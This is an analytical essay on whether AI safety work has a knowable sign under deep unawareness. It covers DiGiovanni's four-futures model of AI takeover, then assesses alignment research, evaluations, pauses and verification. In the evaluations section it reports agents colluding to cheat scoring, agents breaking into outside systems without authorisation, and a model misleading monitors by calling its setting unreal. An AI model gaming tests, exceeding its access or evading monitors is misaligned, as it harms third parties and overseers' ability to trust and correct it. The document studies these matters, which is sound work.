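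DiGiovanni answers that a vague understanding prevents a comparison only when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Suppose moving also has an advantage of 7 on the listed considerations, with the same weight of 0.7, but the unlisted ones are worth between −5 and 5 on average. The total is then between 3.4 and 6.4, so moving is better however the person fills in the details. The range is this narrow because most of the surprises will be familiar kinds of thing, such as a bad landlord or a new friend, and the person is thinking mainly about their own life over the next few decades. If they cared about the total consequences of moving over a thousand years, they would be in the same position as the donor.

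The threshold explains how the two cases could differ, but someone still has to show that long-run comparisons fall on the wrong side of it. DiGiovanni argues that people understand the causes of long-run effects much less well, and that they have more often discovered considerations that reverse the sign of an action. The second claim is open to doubt because the clearest known reversals, like the rescue of the young Hitler, are mostly cases of simple cluelessness. But a short list of reversals isn't very reassuring when nobody has observed the long-run results that would reveal more of them. A donor has to defend some range for the catch-all unless they are willing to bracket it, which means setting aside effects that nobody can assess. Both sides have little evidence about how wide that range should be.

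### Protection against unforeseen disasters

Engineers design bridges to hold much more than the load they expect, and the spare strength also protects against some dangers they haven't thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a similar argument for robust satisficing: an option that does acceptably well in the known scenarios may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in the unknown ones. They compare this argument with work by Grant and Quiggin, but are not sure they endorse it. They find no clear evidence that the planners who developed robust decision making had this reason in mind. The method does reduce unawareness more directly, by revealing some overlooked futures and plans.

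The argument works only if the unforeseen dangers resemble the known ones in some relevant way. Extra strength helps a bridge survive an unusually heavy lorry, but not a flood that washes away the ground beneath it. T's results in the five models are encouraging if they all come from some general advantage, such as leaving the foundation free to stop. The results are much less encouraging if the staff adjusted T to suit each model in turn, because the staff could not have adjusted it for a sixth that nobody had thought of.

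Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, propose a more specific rule for people who know that they may be missing something. It requires a secure option, one whose results do not depend on surprises. The strong form of the rule rejects any other option that past experience suggests is open to unfavourable surprises. Grant and Quiggin consider this too cautious. It would rule out even paying for a study to look for hidden dangers, because the money would be lost if the study led the decision-maker to cancel the project. Their modified rule allows a risky option if a fallback limits the possible loss to less than the expected gain.

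Suppose a project will gain 10 if it has no hidden hazard and lose 60 if it has one. A study costs 2 and always reveals the hazard in time to cancel the project. If the probability of a hazard is 30 per cent, going ahead without the study has an expected value of −11. Doing the study first has an expected value of

0.7 × (10 − 2) + 0.3 × (−2) = 5.

The foundation doesn't need to know the exact probability, because doing the study first is better than rejecting the project outright as long as the probability is below 80 per cent. Grant and Quiggin prove more generally that, under their assumptions, the modified rule does better than the strong one if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. They regard this condition as more or less part of what "surprise" means.

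These rules require a secure option, and doing nothing is not always secure. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon pricing and the precautionary principle*, argues that carrying on as usual is the option most exposed to surprises from climate change, because scientists understand some climate feedbacks poorly. Quiggin thinks economists can predict the cost of cutting emissions much better, and estimates that a 90 per cent cut between 2010 and 2050 would cost between 1.8 and 4.2 per cent of GDP. A low target for greenhouse gases also leaves room for a fallback. If the target were 450 parts per million and the climate turned out to be more sensitive than expected, emergency measures might bring the effective concentration down to about 350. With a higher target, these measures would be less likely to bring it low enough.

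Quiggin's secure option, cutting emissions, counts as secure because its economic costs over a few decades are fairly predictable. Over a thousand years, it would also affect who is born, which countries grow rich and when people develop new technologies, so its total effect is open to surprises too. Similarly, keeping the money carries little risk for the donor considering mosquito nets, but the effects on the distant future are no easier to foresee than those of the nets. If neither choice is secure, Grant and Quiggin's rules do not apply.

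## A worked case: reducing the risk of AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems would permanently disempower humans and run the world according to their own aims. Preventing one seems about as safe a goal as anyone could choose, so it is a hard case for people who doubt that we can tell whether such efforts do more good than harm. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, divides the question into two parts, using a framework by Anni Leskelä:

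- Outcome robustness is confidence that the state of the world an action aims at is better than the alternatives.
- Implementation robustness is confidence that the action moves the world towards that state and not towards a worse one.

For a drug to be a good treatment for high blood pressure, lowering blood pressure has to be good for the patient, and the drug has to lower it without side effects that outweigh the benefit. As with a drug, mild side effects don't rule out an action.

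### Would humans run the future better?

The case for preventing a takeover is strong for people alive today, since they might lose their lives or all control over them. Carl Shulman argues that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify work against catastrophes on this scale. American government agencies spend up to $4 million to save one life, and at that rate the death of everyone in the country would be a loss of $1,300 trillion. The argument doesn't depend on any view about the far future, but for that reason it can't settle whether prevention is good overall.

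In a 2026 summary of the argument, DiGiovanni names Shulman, Matthew Adelstein and Joseph Carlsmith as defenders of reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They think this work still looks good even after accounting for a long list of strange considerations. DiGiovanni thinks the case needs much more careful development.

Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, does take the strange considerations seriously. *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) considers whether atoms might be conscious, or whether one brain might contain an enormous number of separate minds. People in the far future would have far better technology for promoting whatever turns out to matter most, so we don't need to work out today what that is, as long as we help civilisation survive with good values. *A Stranger Priority?*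 (Carlsmith, 2022) examines other ideas that could upset the simplest case for focusing on the long run, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. DiGiovanni cites Carlsmith's thesis for the goal of making civilisation wiser, which would also help later generations deal with such ideas.

This is a better argument against extinction than against takeover. AI systems that ran the world would also have advanced technology, and they might be better philosophers than we are. Someone who prefers human control must also believe that humans would be more likely than AI systems to use their power for what matters. Commenters on Adelstein's post raise a second problem. On many of the strange views, the existence of people is bad overall, so a large human future would be the worst possible result.

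According to DiGiovanni, human and AI rulers might differ in how much they reflect before permanently fixing their values, how they approach philosophy, and how well they cooperate. An AI takeover might fill the reachable universe with paperclips, or it might leave humans 1 per cent of that universe, which would still be vastly more than the Earth. Under either human or AI rule, most minds could be digital, and their treatment might matter more than anything that happens to biological humans. Aliens complicate the comparison further because they may settle space that nobody from Earth does, and may use it better or worse.

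Some people suspect that AI rule could be better than human rule. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how AI safety work might backfire, includes the worry that humans would impose their "dumb ideas" on the future forever, when better reasoners might have done more with it. But humans know what happiness and suffering are like, and many care about them, while an AI system with arbitrary aims might not. That seems a fair reason to lean towards human control, though it is hard to say how strong.

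### Moral views for and against prevention

*Existential risk as common cause* argues that reducing existential risk serves a wide variety of goals, since most goals need someone around to pursue them. It also lists people who don't have this reason to work on it, including egoists, people who put duties to those close to them above any number of strangers, and people who are well over 99 per cent confident that nothing can change the chance of extinction. The list also includes people who believe in honouring values rather than promoting them, and who would, for example, refuse to lie even if lying led to more honesty overall.

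Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case for focusing on the far future, which relies on examples of existential risk, survives risk aversion, extra concern for the worst off and several views about the value of creating people. However, *Should longtermists recommend hastening*, a paper on human extinction, considers whether risk aversion could point the other way. Suppose survival has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth −60, while extinction is worth zero. The expected value of survival is 36. One kind of risk-averse rule starts from the worst result and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability:

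−60 + 0.6² × 160 = −2.4.

Someone who followed this rule would prefer extinction. But they wouldn't necessarily welcome a takeover, because AI systems might settle the universe and fill it with something terrible. Similarly, people who care mainly about reducing suffering may have doubts about helping humanity spread through space, and still want to prevent a takeover by AI systems that would create suffering on a huge scale.

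Animals make the comparison harder. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that animals probably dominate the value of today's world because there are so many of them. It also argues that their lives are probably bad on average. Humans may be improving matters by reducing the number of wild animals. If so, a takeover that removed humans but left the forests alone would be bad for animals, while one that covered the planet in data centres might be good for them by this standard. The paper also discusses the view that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering.

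Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calls the value of humanity's future an "impossibly grand question" in its full generality. Even people who are sure that survival is good need to know how good it is before they can rank it against other priorities. In the case of AI takeover, they also have to judge how good the AI-run future that replaced a human one would be. A wide range of moral views support preventing takeover, but the support is therefore firmest from those that give the most weight to people alive now.

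### Ten points of benefit and one of harm

Suppose everyone agreed that rule by benevolent humans would be better than rule by rogue AI systems, and that rule by malevolent humans would be worse than either. In an example of DiGiovanni's, an intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from the rogue outcome to the benevolent one, and 1 point from the rogue outcome to the malevolent one. If *B*, *R* and *M* are the values of the benevolent, rogue and malevolent outcomes, the total effect is

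0.10 × (*B* − *R*) − 0.01 × (*R* − *M*).

This is positive only if the benevolent outcome is better than the rogue outcome by more than a tenth of the gap between the rogue and malevolent outcomes. If *R* is 0.5 and *M* is −0.5, for example, *B* has to be above 0.6. The intervention adds 0.04 units of value if *B* is 1 and subtracts 0.005 if *B* is 0.55.

The example favours the intervention by assuming that everyone is certain of the order of the outcomes and knows exactly how the probabilities change. It can still be unclear whether the intervention is good or bad overall, because people may be unable to say how far apart the outcomes are. Reducing the harmful shift would help a great deal. If only a tenth of a point went to the malevolent outcome, that outcome could be up to 100 times as far below the rogue one. But for someone who thinks that no amount of good can outweigh the worst human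 tyranny, and that rogue AI would bring nothing as bad, any shift towards such tyranny would be too much.

Malevolent rule is a realistic danger. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatical ideologies were a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. In *Quotes*, Karnofsky worries about "the wrong humans taking over the world" as well as AI systems doing so, and says that reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to seize power for itself, but it is also more useful to an owner who wants to seize power.

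### The model with four futures

DiGiovanni's main case study adds a catch-all and makes the probabilities uncertain too. Its intervention is work on AI control, meaning safeguards that keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if their aims are bad. The model sorts futures into four groups:

- Rogue: AI systems disempower humans, fix their own values for good and settle space.
- Benevolent: relatively benevolent humans do the same with their values.
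- Malevolent: relatively malevolent humans do so.
- Other: everything else, including futures in which nobody from Earth settles space.

The total effect is the change in each group's probability multiplied by that group's value, summed over the four groups. The changes in probability must sum to zero, so DiGiovanni estimates three of them, and the fourth, for Malevolent, follows. The units are set so that Rogue is worth between 0 and 1.

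With every estimate at the middle of its range, control work lowers the probability of Rogue by 0.5 percentage points and raises the probabilities of Benevolent and Other by 0.25 points each. The total effect is then slightly positive, at about 1.9 thousandths of a unit. The table shows how this total changes when one estimate at a time moves to either end of its range. The middle values are only a convenient starting point, because DiGiovanni doesn't regard them as best guesses.

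| Estimate | Range | Total at the low end (thousandths) | Total at the high end (thousandths) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Change in probability of Rogue | −2 to 1 points | −8.6 | 12.4 |
| Change in probability of Benevolent | −0.5 to 1 points | −7.9 | 11.6 |
| Change in probability of Other | −2.1 to 2.6 points | −18.1 | 21.9 |
| Value of Rogue | 0 to 1 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Value of Benevolent | 0.2 to 2 | −0.4 | 4.1 |
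| Value of Malevolent | −0.5 to 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Value of Other | −0.2 to 1.5 | −0.3 | 4.0 |

Six of the seven estimates can each make the total negative on their own. The changes in probability matter much more than the values, and the largest swing comes from the catch-all. The value of Malevolent has no effect here only because its probability doesn't change when the other estimates are in the middle of their ranges.

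In the first row, the total improves as takeover becomes more likely because the extra probability comes from Malevolent, which is worth less than Rogue. If that probability came from Benevolent instead, the same increase in Rogue would make the total about −7.1. Whether lowering the risk of takeover makes the total better or worse in this model therefore depends on which future becomes more likely in its place.

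### How the sign changes

DiGiovanni illustrates the two kinds of robustness with three pairs of cases. In the first pair, control work lowers the probability of Rogue by 2 points. Benevolent gains 1 point, Other gains 0.9 and Malevolent gains 0.1. Rogue is worth 0.7, Malevolent −0.2 and Other nothing. If Benevolent is worth 2, the total in thousandths is

−20 × 0.7 + 10 × 2 + 1 × (−0.2) = 5.8.

If Benevolent is worth only 0.2, the total is −12.2. DiGiovanni presents this pair as a test of outcome robustness, meaning whether Benevolent is better than Rogue. But the total is positive only when Benevolent is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as Rogue. Nearly half of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Other, which is worth nothing here, so the pair also tests how the intervention redistributes probability.

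The second pair concerns whether control work lowers the risk of takeover at all. Such work might make AI companies complacent, speed up the development of more capable systems, or attract people who would have reduced the risk more in another job. With one set of values, the total is 0.5 if the probability of Rogue falls by half a point, but −4.5 if it rises by half a point at the expense of Other.

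In the third pair, the probability of Rogue falls by 0.2 points in both cases. If Benevolent gains all 0.2 points, the total is 1.0. If Other gains four fifths of them, the total is −0.3. The total is negative whenever Other's share exceeds 62.5 per cent. DiGiovanni's example of such a side effect is a race between great powers that leads to a war with new weapons of mass destruction. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* adds that the proposed ways of reducing extinction risk also affect how much animals suffer.

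Some people who work on AI safety share these doubts. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Karnofsky as saying that the odds of doing good are probably "worse than 51/49", although he considers AI safety a great cause and is excited to work in it. If the possible good and harm are equally large, odds of 51 to 49 give an expected value of 2 per cent of whatever is at stake, which could be enormous. But the expected value is negative if the possible harm is more than about 4 per cent larger than the possible good, and nobody can measure either of them that accurately.

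### How much the model proves

DiGiovanni says that the numbers come "out of thin air", and argues that this is the point, because we have no grounds for narrower ranges. The model therefore shows only what follows if the ranges are reasonable, not that the sign is indeterminate. A defender of AI safety could dispute the ranges by arguing, for instance, that careful researchers would notice and stop a project that was raising the risk of takeover. If the high end for Rogue were 0 instead of 1, the second pair would disappear.

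The model also treats the values of the futures as independent, so it can combine an excellent Rogue future with a poor Benevolent one. This may make the ranges of the total wider than they need to be, because some of our uncertainty affects both futures. If settling space turns out to be good, it probably raises the value of each. If Benevolent were always worth 0.2 more than Rogue, it would be better under every assignment, even though the two ranges overlap. A defender doesn't have to value either future precisely if there is a good argument about the difference between them.

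In another respect, the model is too favourable to the intervention, because it assumes that control work never changes how good each future is. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people can influence the long run in many ways besides reducing existential risk, and that concentrating on that risk alone can be harmful. Suppose humans have an 80 per cent chance of staying in control, a human-run future is worth 1 and an AI-run future is worth 0. A policy that raises the chance to 82 per cent but makes the human-run future 5 per cent worse lowers the expected value from 0.8 to 0.779. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* points out that a lot can still go wrong if humans keep control.

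Control work would still lack clear support under a less demanding rule. In a prize-winning essay described in *Results*, Magnus Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead of requiring one action to be better under every assignment. One suggested measure takes the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value and divides it by half the sum of the ranges' widths. If every combination of DiGiovanni's estimates is possible, the total for control work runs from −84.5 to 92 thousandths. Compared with doing nothing, control work then scores about 0.04, whereas a score of 1 or more would mean it was better across the whole range. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. Lowering the top estimate for Other from 2.6 points to 2.1 would make the score negative.

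### The argument from lock-in

Most of what people do today will have little effect in a thousand years. DiGiovanni's four futures come from a common response to this problem, which the case study traces to Tarsney and to Greaves and MacAskill. The response is that some events may put the world into a lasting state, called an attractor state. Extinction is the clearest example, since an extinct species doesn't come back. A takeover by AI systems that can copy themselves and preserve their aims might be another. If such an event could happen within decades, we can affect the distant future by influencing that nearer event.

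Lock-in can make an action's effect last far longer, but it multiplies the possible harm by as much as the possible good, and so leaves the sign as uncertain as before. If the effect has a probability *r* of being wiped out each year, it lasts 1/*r* years on average. That is 100 years when *r* is 1 per cent, and a million years when *r* is one in a million. Suppose the evidence allows a yearly effect anywhere between a loss of 1 unit and a gain of 2. The total then lies between −100 and 200 over 100 years, and between minus one million and two million over a million years.

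Lock-in makes it easier in one way to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad. Judging a donation for mosquito nets requires forecasting population, politics and technology for centuries, and any later event might reverse the result. With lock-in, most of the forecasting ends when the state becomes fixed, so preventing takeover is a better candidate for robustness than most actions with long-run aims. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has experience of shaping the values of systems more intelligent than humans, and that an action meant to prevent one kind of lock-in can affect the chances of the others. The forecast is shorter but still concerns events unlike any in the past. One also has to know which locked-in state is better, and the fact that a state will last doesn't show whether it is good.

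The effects of preventing a takeover may also not last as long as those of the takeover would have. Humans who keep control this decade could lose it in the next. If the risk is 5 per cent in every decade, they have about a 60 per cent chance of remaining in control for a century. Prevention has a permanent effect only if it leads to a lasting state of safety, and whoever holds power then may decide what that state is like.

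*Inter-cluster travel would end unawareness* (2026), an essay written for the Effective Altruism Forum's competition, argues that physics could settle whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad. If spacecraft can travel between clusters of galaxies, nearly all future value will lie in a civilisation that spreads to millions of clusters. The author thinks this civilisation could guarantee a positive result by having simple machines maintain comfortable living conditions for pigs. If two actions differed only in how likely they made this future, the one that made it more likely would then be better. But whoever sends the spacecraft might not use this ability, and malevolent rulers could use the same machines to preserve something horrible. The argument also relies on one form of utilitarianism, and the author accepts that people who care only about preventing suffering would prefer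 a universe without life.

Adelstein borrows a comparison from the philosopher William MacAskill, who imagines living through every human life in turn. Even if humanity lasted only a million years with a tenth of today's population, 99.5 per cent of that combined life would still lie ahead. One commenter, Vasco Grilo, doubts that a newborn a few seconds old could do anything differently to improve the rest of its life. People worried about takeover know more than a newborn does, and can at least name some of the dangers. Whether they know enough depends on the particular action, because the model's results vary most with how an action changes the probabilities.

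## AI safety actions tested one by one

Advice about AI safety often favours work that should help however the technology develops. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is an example. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI by 2029, while the median answer in a large survey of researchers, for machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. The report therefore recommends investments that make sense whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different kind of technology. These include evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research. Aggressive near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense only if AGI is close.

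This is robustness only across timelines. The scenarios differ in when and how AGI arrives, but not in whether humans would run the far future better than AI systems or in how much animals matter. A laboratory for evaluating AI could be useful in both 2030 and 2050 and still have long-run effects that nobody can assess. Sarma and colleagues also say that, for the American government, doing well across scenarios means keeping its competitive advantage. Someone who thinks competition with China is a main cause of takeover risk might count that as a harm. The scenarios therefore leave out some models of takeover risk as well as most disagreements about long-run value.

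Sarma and colleagues also worry that fear of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending, and that badly designed rules may favour large companies or hold back defensive uses of AI. They add that much of the preparation would come too late on the shortest timelines. Early in 2026 they described AI models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in fields such as cybersecurity, but by July AI agents had broken into a real company's systems.

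One can test each action against more than timelines by asking which models it helps or does harm in, compared with not taking it, and what recent evidence supports those models. The answer may depend on whether "good" means fewer near-term harms, a lower risk of AI takeover or a better long-run future overall.

### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It helps if developers use the results and their systems would otherwise have behaved worse. There is some direct evidence that it can change behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing a task. In one simulated test, its Claude Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per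 cent for two newer models.

The exercises may explain only part of this improvement, because Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test may be a poor guide to what they would do in a real system.

Alignment research can backfire by speeding up AI development. Customers want systems that follow instructions, so a technique that makes a model safer often makes it easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and later helped make chatbots commercially successful. Revenue from safer products can pay for more capable ones, which leaves less time to solve the remaining safety problems.

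Better safety techniques may lead developers to take more risks. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that spreading such techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors will accept bigger gambles than is good for humanity. Suppose a new technique would cut a system's chance of causing a catastrophe from 40 per cent to 15 per cent. The technique greatly reduces expected harm if the developer would have launched the system anyway. But if the developer launches only because of the technique, the risk rises from zero to 15 per cent.

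If *q* is the probability that the developer would have launched without the technique, the technique reduces the risk when

0.4 × *q* > 0.15,

which means that *q* must be above 37.5 per cent. Competition therefore makes this kind of backfire less likely, because companies in a close race are more likely to launch whatever the risk. It also makes it more likely that they use any extra safety to move faster.

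Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this as the central unknown in deciding how fast AI should develop. For alignment research on its own, low productivity mostly means a small benefit rather than a harm. We can therefore be fairly confident that the research reduces near-term harms, at least where developers would release their systems anyway. Whether it reduces the risk of AI takeover also depends on how developers respond to it.

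### Capability evaluations

Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, including dangerous things, so that developers and governments can demand stronger safeguards before release. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reports in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. It also found that companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could be fooled.

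In 2026 some of the tests themselves caused harm. That July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

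The evaluation was therefore both the setting for the misbehaviour and the source of its main motive. But it was probably not the only cause. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar trouble, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth incident. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. They were running without the safeguards that protect released models, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The four incidents involved only seven runs, so harm on this scale seems rare, although the search relied partly on Claude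 to review the suspicious transcripts.

Better isolation would prevent many such accidents, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four. But it would not have prevented every incident that year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Claude Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions, after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

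These incidents don't seem to make evaluations harmful on balance in the near term. The damage was limited, and the companies learned about behaviour they had failed to predict. Anthropic says its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that it has since added tests for it. Still, evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do, and as models become more capable, an escape from a test could do much more damage.

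A test can also do harm by giving false reassurance. Suppose 10 per cent of new models are dangerous and a test catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones while passing every safe one. A model that passes still has about a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous. The test prevents some dangerous releases if the developer would otherwise have released every model, but leads to some if the developer would otherwise have released none. Mengesha cites research showing that even sophisticated evaluations fail to capture how risks develop in the real world. In a trial by Anthropic, new monitors that read a model's reasoning failed to flag what Claude Mythos 5 had done because they treated as true its claim that nothing around it was real.

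The people who run or commission tests may also have reasons not to find anything. Anthropic's earlier safety policy required costly safeguards, or even a pause, once a model reached certain capability levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, reports that the company worried this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached those levels. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping evaluators outside the leading AI companies. That would help with the conflict of interest, but outside evaluators would still need access to the models and someone willing to act on the results.

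### Slowing or pausing development

A pause is the hardest of these actions to judge, because the arguments on both sides are strong and concern the same few years. Supporters say that safety research is falling behind and needs time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that nobody knows at what point AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, so governments should set conservative limits rather than risk passing it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord points out that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths.

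Time helps only if people use it well. Gan distinguishes the danger that builds up each month a given system is in use from the danger that comes with each step to a stronger system. A pause stops the second kind for as long as it lasts but not the first. If *H* is the total danger added up over time, then

chance of catastrophe = 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

Gan's scenario starts with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judges that full-speed development would carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, or an *H* of 1.386. Suppose a year's pause adds 0.12 to *H* because existing systems remain in use. If safety research during that year halves the later danger, *H* falls to 0.813 and the chance of catastrophe to 56 per cent. If the research achieves nothing, *H* rises to 1.506 and the chance to 78 per cent. The pause reduces the overall risk only if research removes more than about 9 per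 cent of the later danger.

A pause could do better than this if companies spent it almost entirely on safety research. Because computing power keeps growing, a company could then repeat its original development path with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for more safety work. In Gan's scenario, this leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if safety research is productive enough to keep the company below a monthly limit on risk. These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The model also leaves out how a rival would behave, which is the basis of the best objection to a pause.

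If a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may overtake it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 warns that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Suppose a careful company has a 60 per cent chance of being first to build a dangerous system and would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. Its rival's chance of causing one would be 30 per cent. The overall risk is

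0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18.

If a pause halves the careful company's risk but cuts its chance of being first to 30 per cent, the overall risk rises to 22.5 per cent. The pause helps only if the company keeps at least a 48 per cent chance of being first. If both companies pause and both halve their risk, the overall risk falls to 9 per cent.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that the company entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. But the paper agrees that one company could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer, and says the same is true of countries. There is some evidence that other countries would carry on. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that the Chinese government adviser Gao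 Wen said at a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount". But a remark at a forum is weak evidence of what a government would do if offered a deal.

A joint pause avoids much of this problem but is hard to arrange. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the simplest version sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does. Adding shared dangers, such as misaligned AI, could make cooperation possible. The case for a joint pause therefore depends partly on whether both governments believe the danger is real.

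A pause also has to end, and Ord warns that computing power could accumulate in the meantime and that many developers could gather just below the limit, ready to race once it lifts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) identifies a related problem during the pause itself. Because computing power keeps growing, a secret project that starts later can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, even if it starts just as far behind. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret project that would take a year if it began at the start of the pause would take a little under four months if it began two years later.

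Whether delaying AI seems worthwhile also depends on moral views. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people alive today will die of disease and old age without better medicine. The paper often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many existing people as would die because of it. Someone who also counts future generations, and expects their lives to be good, would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction.

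Bostrom adds that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. If governments exempted military projects, a pause might move the most dangerous work into programmes with less public oversight. A late, short and verified pause by all leading developers has the best chance of reducing takeover risk, but only if safety research makes enough progress during the pause. A long pause by a single careful company looks much worse.

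### Transparency and verification

Transparency means letting outsiders know what AI companies are doing, and verification means letting inspectors check it. Near-term harms are easier to prevent when people know about them, and the 2026 incidents are an example. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and METR took no payment. But the agreement covered only a week of activity and excluded some questions, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, have independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

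Companies' first accounts of their own failures may be too favourable. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It says it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. Other companies might not correct themselves without outside scrutiny.

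Openness may also help companies and governments cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which people could prevent a simulated climate disaster by contributing enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha thinks coordination could improve, without any legal commitment, if each company disclosed how it would respond to warning signs.

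Whether disclosure backfires depends mostly on what people disclose. Details of a new capability could help rivals copy it or convince a government that it is losing a race. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that companies publish who can make which decisions and what limits they would set, while keeping capabilities secret. This avoids most of the danger, although it doesn't require anybody to slow down. Disclosure that a rival lacks safeguards could also lead a careful company to weaken its own. Mengesha points out that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them.

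Verification matters most for an agreement to slow down AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that limits on training could give rival countries time to solve safety problems, but that each needs to know the other is complying. In Plan A, the proposal that *Agreements Have a Clock* examines, the United States and China declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train new models only in audited facilities.

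Verification by counting chips works for AI that needs enormous data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that secret facilities may undermine its plan, and that the plan would fail if a method using far less computing power succeeded. RAND's advice is meant to hold even if such a change occurs, so counting chips fails part of RAND's test. Skilled evaluators and forums for negotiation would still be useful.

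International control also concentrates power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers replacing the competing companies with a single global project. This could balance development and safety research better, but the project might become powerful relative to any one country. That concentration of power may be worth accepting to reduce takeover risk, but its effect on total long-run value depends heavily on who would control the project and whether anyone could remove them.

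### Public warnings and movement building

Public warnings can make cooperation possible by showing that many people are worried. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of its release.

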